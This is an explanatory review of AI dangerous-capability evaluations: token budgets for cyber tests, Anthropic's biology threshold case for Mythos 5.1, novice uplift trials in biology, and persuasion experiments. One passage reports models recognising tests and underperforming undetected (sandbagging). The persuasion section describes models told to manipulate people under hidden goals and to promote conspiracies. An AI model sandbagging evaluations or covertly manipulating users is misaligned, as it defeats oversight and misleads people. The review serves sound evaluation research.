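Turning off a model's safeguards doesn't guarantee its best performance. Anthropic's experts mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, and it still refused or did poorly on a small share of dangerous or potentially dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions much.

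### When to stop trying

A tester can always try another prompt or double the budget again, so she needs some way to decide when she has done enough. One way is to check whether the score is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues look at how much the last doubling of the token budget added and convert that into a rate per tenfold increase:

*g* = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

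They call the remaining growth weak if *g*, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, is below one percentage point. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling must add less than 0.3 points. If a model scores 40.0% with 5 million tokens and 40.9% with 10 million, *g* is about 3, and a tester using this rule should continue.

By this measure, many cyber tests stop too soon. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed on AISI's puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. AISI points out that a score still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on what the model can do.

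The rule is less reliable when there are few tasks. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is one or two successful runs. With FrontierMath's 12 problems, one success adds 1.7 points, so a model can meet the rule only if no run succeeds for the first time in the second half of the budget. That could easily happen by chance.

A score may also level off for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, such as a time limit or a scaffold that loses track of earlier work. It may also level off with one kind of effort but not another. On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, but repeated submissions added 14.2 points. Testers should therefore also check how the failed runs ended. Failure is very weak evidence of inability if the model ran out of tokens halfway through a promising attack, and stronger evidence if it had plenty of tokens left and kept returning to the same mistaken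 idea.

The tester doesn't always need to find the model's limit. If her threat model is a criminal with a few thousand dollars, she can stop once she has tested beyond what he could afford. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens (those the model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (those it writes). At those prices, a run of 50 million tokens costs between $400 and $2,000. Many criminals could afford that for a valuable target, so the developer learns little about them from a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens. The tester should also leave some margin, because the same number of tokens may cost much less a year later.

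High-budget tests are expensive, so AISI is working on ways to predict their results from cheaper runs. It also wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a larger budget stops helping a model solve harder tasks. Until such methods exist, a tester who runs out of money while scores are still rising can say only that the model failed with that budget, or that she cannot rule out the capability.

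### Arguing that a model can't do something

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, assess evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability by asking three questions:

- Is the proxy task a valid test of the ability?
- Is the model's performance on it really poor?
- Does the result transfer to the conditions in which people will use the model?

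These questions help in judging a dispute over Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for replacing rare weapons experts. One of the tests for that threshold involves designing RNA sequences. The model receives a set of sequences, each with a score from an unnamed laboratory measurement, and has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has given the same task to 57 people drawn from the strongest American candidates in machine learning for biology. The sequences are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

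The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had a graphics processor, one million tokens and up to two hours of tool use. An outside review of Anthropic's assessment estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers were concerned that a larger budget would have produced better results. They recommended that Anthropic raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or explain why one million tokens was enough.

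The gap was much larger in dollars than in hours, which were nearly equal for the two sides. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour. Two to three hours of that time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, before counting the graphics processor. The model's price is the better measure of whether Anthropic could have given it more, and Anthropic could have done so cheaply.

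Anthropic's results also suggest that more resources might have helped. In a second version of the task, Mythos 5.1 had two million tokens, 24 hours of tool use and eight graded reports on attempts by an earlier model, and it improved on every measure. Anthropic added the reports and the larger budget at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the budget.

The reviewers still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. Their complaint about the RNA test's small budget doesn't undermine that verdict, because the model did well on the test. On average, it beat at least three quarters of the people at both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person at prediction. Anthropic regards this skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. The small budget would have been a serious objection if Anthropic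 had relied on a poor score, but here it means only that the model might have scored even higher with a larger one. The budget could still matter for Anthropic's higher benchmark on this test, which requires the model's average to exceed the best person's score.

The case against CB-2 rests mainly on tests in which people worked with the model. These people found that it rarely had new ideas, kept returning to the same design however they prompted it, and made overly optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Better prompts and scaffolds reduced some of these weaknesses, but Anthropic reports that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". This is better evidence of inability than a single low score, because people tried to overcome the gaps and couldn't. It would be more convincing if Anthropic said how hard they tried, and if more experts had taken part.

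It is less certain that these results apply to the final model, because most of these people used the earlier version with safeguards off, and Anthropic suspects that version's weaknesses were somewhat worse. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, so it kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence. It also warns that its short, tightly defined automated tests may miss ways a more capable model makes biological research more productive in general. A team with months to work could learn to use the model better than Anthropic's testers did.

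Negative claims also depend on the model performing as well as it can, and models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to. If a model were doing this, more runs would not help, because every run could fail for the same reason. A verified success would still count in full, since a model can't fake a working exploit.

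## Trials of whether AI helps people do biological work

A model's uplift is how much better people do with its help. Its score on a written test doesn't measure this, so researchers run uplift trials, in which they give people a task and compare those who have the model with those who don't.

Trials with models from 2025 have produced very different results. With a model's help, novices did three to four times as well on hard biology problems at a computer. In another trial, participants with a model's help wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored two and a half times as high. But in a laboratory, novices with models completed a sequence of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

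### How an uplift trial works

The researchers recruit people who resemble the user in their threat model, such as students with no laboratory training, and randomly assign them to groups with or without access to the model. If volunteers could choose, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick the model, and the comparison would partly measure their motivation or skill. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, apart from their access to the model.

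The control group has the internet but no AI. An attacker already has search engines, textbooks and videos, so a comparison with people who had none of these would overstate the model's effect by including help available elsewhere. The other group has both the internet and the model, ideally with the model's safeguards off so that refusals don't lower the group's results.

Graders should not know which group produced the work, because a grader who expects the model to help may be more generous to the people who had it. Participants will still know whether they have a chatbot, though, and this may change how hard they try.

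Researchers can report uplift as a difference between success rates or as a ratio. If 2% of controls and 6% of model users succeed, the difference is four percentage points and the ratio is three. Ratios can look dramatic when few controls succeed, and the results of one or two people can change them a great deal.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that "uplift" can mean either a harmful gain in ability or any improvement in human performance. It recommends describing a trial by the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative the control group had. Such a description makes it clear that an eight-week trial of students doesn't show what a trained virologist could do in a year.

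### Planning on paper

The early trials tested planning and finding information. In a 2024 trial by RAND, an American research organisation, people with a language model did not write significantly better plans for a biological attack than people without one. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published the same year, found small gains that were not statistically significant. Such trials remained rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

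In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The controls had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but doesn't report whether participants were assigned at random or whether the graders knew who had used Claude.

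The controls scored 25% ± 13% on average, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and people with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. Its threat analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8×, and the level of significant additional risk at 5×. (With controls at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4×, so no model could have reached the higher figure.)

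The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8×, but not clearly below it. Anthropic doesn't say what "±" means. If it marks a 95% interval, the average for Opus 4 could be anywhere from 50% to 76%, which is 2.0 to 3.0 times the controls' 25%. The controls' average is just as uncertain, and its uncertainty affects the ratio more because the average is smaller. Accounting for the uncertainty in both averages, the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 1.4× to 4.4×.

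The "±" might instead describe how widely individual participants' scores varied. With nine people in each group, the ratio for Opus 4 would then run from about 1.7× to 3.7×. Both ranges include 2.8×, so the trial could not show that Opus 4 was under the limit. Anthropic similarly said the result was close enough that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

For Sonnet 4, the range of the ratio depends on what "±" means. If the figures are 95% intervals, the ratio runs from about 0.9× to 3.0×, which again includes the limit. If they describe the variation between participants, it runs from 1.1× to 2.5×, which excludes it. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't need the stronger safeguards. This trial supports that decision only if "±" describes the variation between participants, though Anthropic also had other evidence, including expert testing.

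Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure. A plan that scores 63% may therefore be no more usable than one that scores 25%, although its author may have fewer mistakes left to correct. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that plans made with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures. It calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

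### Biology problems at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems, including several of SecureBio's tests. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

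Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so accuracies of 5% and 17% correspond to odds of 5 to 95 and 17 to 83. With these rounded figures, the odds rose by a factor of 3.9 and accuracy by a factor of 3.4. The gain in accuracy was therefore probably closer to 3.5 times, which is still large.

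Novices with models scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for novices without and 31.0% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

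The written results also depend heavily on ten people. Each worked both with and without models, so differences in talent between the groups can't explain the gain. But ten people are a small sample of the novices who might misuse a model, even if they answer many questions.

The models did not measurably help participants with one task, a long virology problem. Participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the problem was based on, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If they are right, much of the help a model gives a novice is in finding the right source. But the evidence from this task is weak, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused.

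Unlike Anthropic, Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on, but 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This doesn't show that the safeguards would fail against a real attempt, because the figure is based on what participants reported and the study's questions were less openly hazardous than an attacker's would be.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

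*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no protocols, and the participants had to work out which materials to use.

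An independent statistician assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. However, turning off classifiers doesn't remove refusals a model learned in training.

Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples so that the staff who assessed them couldn't tell the groups apart. This mattered because Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial had ended. They didn't yet know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a threshold to favour either.

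The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models succeeded, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The table gives the results for each task, with counts calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
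|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from models, but they could easily have missed one. If two more people in the group with models had finished the core tasks, that group would have been ahead. The interval for the core tasks is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

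The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but both groups did far worse, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%, about one time in four.

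Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This result deserves less weight than a planned one because they designed the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The analysis also assumes that the five tasks are similar enough that results on one are informative about the others.

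For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the group with models. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference.

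The trial didn't test everything a novice would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Passing all five tasks would therefore not show that someone could set up a laboratory or make a virus from start to finish without help.

### Why the results differ

The written and laboratory results differ partly because they were scored differently. Anthropic's graders gave credit for every correct part of a plan, whereas Hong and colleagues' main outcome required people to succeed at three tasks in a row. If Anthropic had counted only plans without a critical failure, every group would have scored zero and there would have been no uplift. Hong and colleagues would have reported a likely benefit if their main outcome had been progress through the steps.

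| Trial | Outcome | With models | Internet only | Uplift (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Average score for a plan | 63% | 25% | 2.5× (1.4–4.4, if "±" is a 95% interval) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on biology problems | just over 17% | about 5% | 4.16× in odds (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Success at all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79× (0.24–2.62) |

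Scoring can't explain the whole gap, because even the pooled estimate of 1.4× per laboratory task is well below the gain on computer problems. Many people would attribute the rest to hands-on skill, and the laboratory results give this some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them.

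But the results for individual tasks don't fit that explanation well. Experts expected growing cells to be hard for novices because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task where models helped most clearly. Models gave no measurable benefit in assembling DNA, which required people to choose the right fragments and reagents. The models often got these choices wrong, so their lack of knowledge caused problems before people's lack of manual skill could. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

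An earlier laboratory pilot by Anthropic also casts doubt on whether hands-on skill is the main obstacle. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people follow fairly basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, and Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. Researchers can't measure much uplift when nearly everyone succeeds without the model, or when nearly everyone fails, as happened with the core tasks in the larger trial. A useful trial therefore needs a task of medium difficulty, which is hard to choose in advance.

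Users' skill also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices who were using them. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture would have given the model much more information.

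Both groups of novices may have fallen short of what the models' own scores would suggest because they used the models poorly. This explains less well why the laboratory participants gained so little, since Zhang and colleagues' participants also used the models poorly and still gained a lot. But bad advice sets people back more in a laboratory, where a wrong reagent can waste a week. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit.

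The eight-week limit may also have held the laboratory group back. People with models were further along than the internet group when the trial ended, and some might have finished with another month. Some of the internet group might have finished too, and the trial can't show which group would have gained more from the extra time.

The age of the models doesn't explain why these three trials disagree, because all of them used models from about the same period, including Claude Opus 4. Model age better explains the difference between the null results published in 2024 and Anthropic's result a year later. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. On the same grading scheme, uplift was 1.53× for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53× for Opus 4, although with groups this small, chance could have had a large effect on these figures.

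### Trials take longer than model releases

New models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available four days before the end. When the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. By August, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic was saying that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give "operational support" on others. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

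A more precise laboratory trial would take even longer to organise. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, using the same kind of one-sided test. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, and each person would need laboratory space for eight weeks.

Researchers can partly avoid the delay by testing a model before its release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial that compared access to a pre-release model with access to the internet. The organisers invited over 7,000 people without specialist expertise and got 527 usable red teams (participants playing attackers) across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They divided the teams into three groups with similar experience of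 language models. If the teams were spread about evenly, each group had some 44 for each type of weapon, several times as many as in Anthropic's trial.

Positive results stay useful for longer than null results. If a model from 2025 helped novices, a more capable successor with the same access and safeguards would probably help them too, even if it did worse on a few tasks. But a successor might help novices even if the 2025 model didn't. Hong and colleagues' finding of no significant benefit was weak evidence about the models they tested, and it is weaker evidence about the models people use now.

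## Experiments on persuasion

In a persuasion experiment, researchers expose people to model output meant to influence them and measure whether their opinions or behaviour change. This differs from a biology trial, where people use a model to do a task.

People often confuse three claims about AI persuasion: that a model can shift opinions in a paid study, that it can do so better than people, and that it can cause harm at scale. Large experiments strongly support the first, and models have outperformed skilled human persuaders in text conversations with strangers. None of these experiments tested harm at scale, so estimates of it depend on assumptions about how many people a model would reach and how long the effects would last.

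### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers usually ask participants how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a persuasive conversation, with a model or a human, or to a control group that gets no persuasion. Some control groups chat with a model about a neutral topic. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Researchers measure the effect as the difference between the groups' average final ratings, rather than the change in each person's rating, because some people would have changed their answer anyway.

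An effect of 10 points means the average rating ended up 10 points higher than it would otherwise have been. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved from 40 to 50, or a fifth might have moved by 50 points while the rest didn't move. Some researchers therefore also count how many people switch from opposing a policy to supporting it.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that people's judgments of how persuasive a message is rarely correlate with its actual effect. The paper criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgments when it rated the persuasion risk of its o1 model in 2024.

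### Shifting opinions in a paid study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical one moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

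The researchers also varied how the models argued. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

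Further training can make a weak model much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model learned from more than 56,000 conversations whose effects had been measured, and most would-be propagandists don't have such data.

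Models can also change what people do, including their political actions and shopping choices. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions, which required giving their name and email address on a separate website. In the larger of two experiments, talking with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose one of five books. Between 22.4% and 61.1% chose a sponsored book, depending on the experimental condition, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

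Effects on opinion may be a poor guide to effects on behaviour. In the petition experiments, the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Providing information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two kinds of effect, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderately strong correlation.

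Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that American state colleges charge state residents. The chatbot initially raised the share of people who agreed by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

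*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again, and the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4–3.3). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it covers only the participants who came back. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

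### Comparing models with human persuaders

Earlier studies disagreed about whether models persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context.

In an early experiment, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*) had 820 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more with it were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. If half the people debating a human moved towards their opponent's view, about 64% of those debating GPT-4 would do so. Without the personal information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

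Personalisation looks much more powerful in the debate experiment than in the 2025 study, where it added less than half a point. But the debate experiment had only 150 debates in each condition, so the true advantage of personalised GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. The 2025 study was much larger and is better evidence about political conversations, though another way of using personal information might be more effective.

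Human persuaders also need a reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to steer others towards particular quiz answers. The quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, so being misled reduced their earnings. They chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a person.

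The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used much more skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or a model.

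| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and no estimate was above the AI average.

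The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The groups of people and models that made more claims were generally more persuasive.

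An AI's advantage is real in a text chat, where nothing forces it to write slowly. It might lose much of that advantage in speech, because nobody can take in 300 words in a second. The experiment also stopped human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better than they did.

In a separate experiment, a model also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The model's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7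 pence is better established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

These experiments show that models can out-persuade skilled strangers over text. They don't show that a model would beat a friend, a doctor, a trusted politician or a canvasser on someone's doorstep. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign videos, though the models they tested were older.

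### Persuasion and manipulation

A model that changes someone's mind with good evidence may have helped them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They count manipulation as a harm even when it fails, so they measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics, which is a propensity, and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

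Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. One of three groups read one-sided information cards. The other two chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal such as promoting a risky fund. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with one of these two groups, and with the other only to pursue its goal, without deceiving anyone or inventing information.

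In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't. But both versions changed people's beliefs at about the same rate, and more often than the cards did. On investments, telling Gemini to manipulate made a detectable difference on only one of four measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, perhaps because they put people off or because Gemini used them when someone was already resisting.

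A developer who counts manipulative tactics would therefore learn little about how much influence a model has. Testing one topic in one country isn't enough either. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every comparison.

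In the 2025 political study, telling one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts made it more persuasive but lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Telling another model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly, rather than what makes a model persuasive. They can still mislead people. In the 2026 debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants suspected lying.

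Models can also persuade people of false claims. When Liu and colleagues had persuaders push the wrong quiz answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. The gap was only 3.5 percentage points when persuaders pushed the right answer, probably because most people would have chosen it anyway. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models are not inherently less persuasive when they promote conspiracy theories than when they debunk them. Later corrections reversed the effect of promoting them, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced it. That instruction is a useful safeguard when the developer controls the model, but a propagandist running his own copy would leave it out.

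### From a paid study to a population

Paid participants have agreed to read what the model writes, whereas outside a study someone first has to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance.

People who think AI persuasion is a serious threat argue that small effects add up. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, a conversation cost Chen and colleagues about five cents in computing, and a small share of the vote can decide a close election. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to chat with voters.

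Sceptics reply that real campaigns persuade very few people. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments on American general elections, which found minimal effects from campaign contact. They also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a video advert's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%.

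The two sides are partly arguing about different numbers in the same calculation:

change in support = share of people reached × share who engage × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

Chen and colleagues ran an advert on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a persuasive model, and offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. If a campaign showed such an advert to half the voters in a country with 40 million, the same rate would produce 180,000 conversations. If each had the effect that Chen and colleagues measured on tuition fees, the policy would gain 23,400 supporters at first (13% of conversations) and keep 9,000 after five weeks (5%), or 0.02% of all voters.

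Now suppose instead that 30% of voters discuss the issue with a chatbot they already use, and someone has secretly instructed it to argue for one side. No advert is necessary, and there are 12 million conversations. The table shows the result if the effect is as large as in the paid study, and if it is only 14% as large. (The 14% is the experts' median for video adverts, since nobody has a good figure for chatbots.)

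| Scenario | Conversations | Supporters gained at first | Still supporters after five weeks | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert shown to half of voters | 180,000 | 23,400 | 9,000 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot that 30% already use, full effect | 12 million | 1.56 million | 600,000 | 1.5% |
| Chatbot that 30% already use, 14% of the effect | 12 million | 218,400 | 84,000 | 0.2% |

A gain of 1.5% could decide a close referendum, while 0.02% almost never would. The model is equally persuasive in the first two rows, so the difference comes entirely from its audience. A more persuasive model would help the advertising campaign very little, because even doubling the effect would gain only 18,000 lasting supporters. A persuader who already has people's attention, such as whoever controls a popular chatbot, is more worrying. But steering millions of conversations would be hard to hide, and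 users might stop trusting the chatbot if the steering were discovered.

Cost comparisons are just as sensitive to assumptions. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots would cost $48–74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video adverts. They assume that adverts keep only 1% of their experimental effect in real campaigns, while chatbots keep all of theirs. They chose 1% because real campaigns have small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per vote, far less than chatbots.

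The calculation also leaves out the opposing messages that voters hear in a real campaign. An opponent could use a persuasive model too, and if both sides have equally good models and equal reach, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that build the models, since they decide which positions a model will argue for. None of these experiments had rival models try to persuade the same person over the course of a campaign.

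Repeated conversations could make the effects larger or smaller. Someone who consults a chatbot every day might come to trust it, and each conversation could renew an effect before it fades. In the quiz experiment, though, Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions while human persuaders did not, possibly because people learned that some of its advice was wrong. People would have less reason to suspect a model that was usually right and misled them only on a few political questions.

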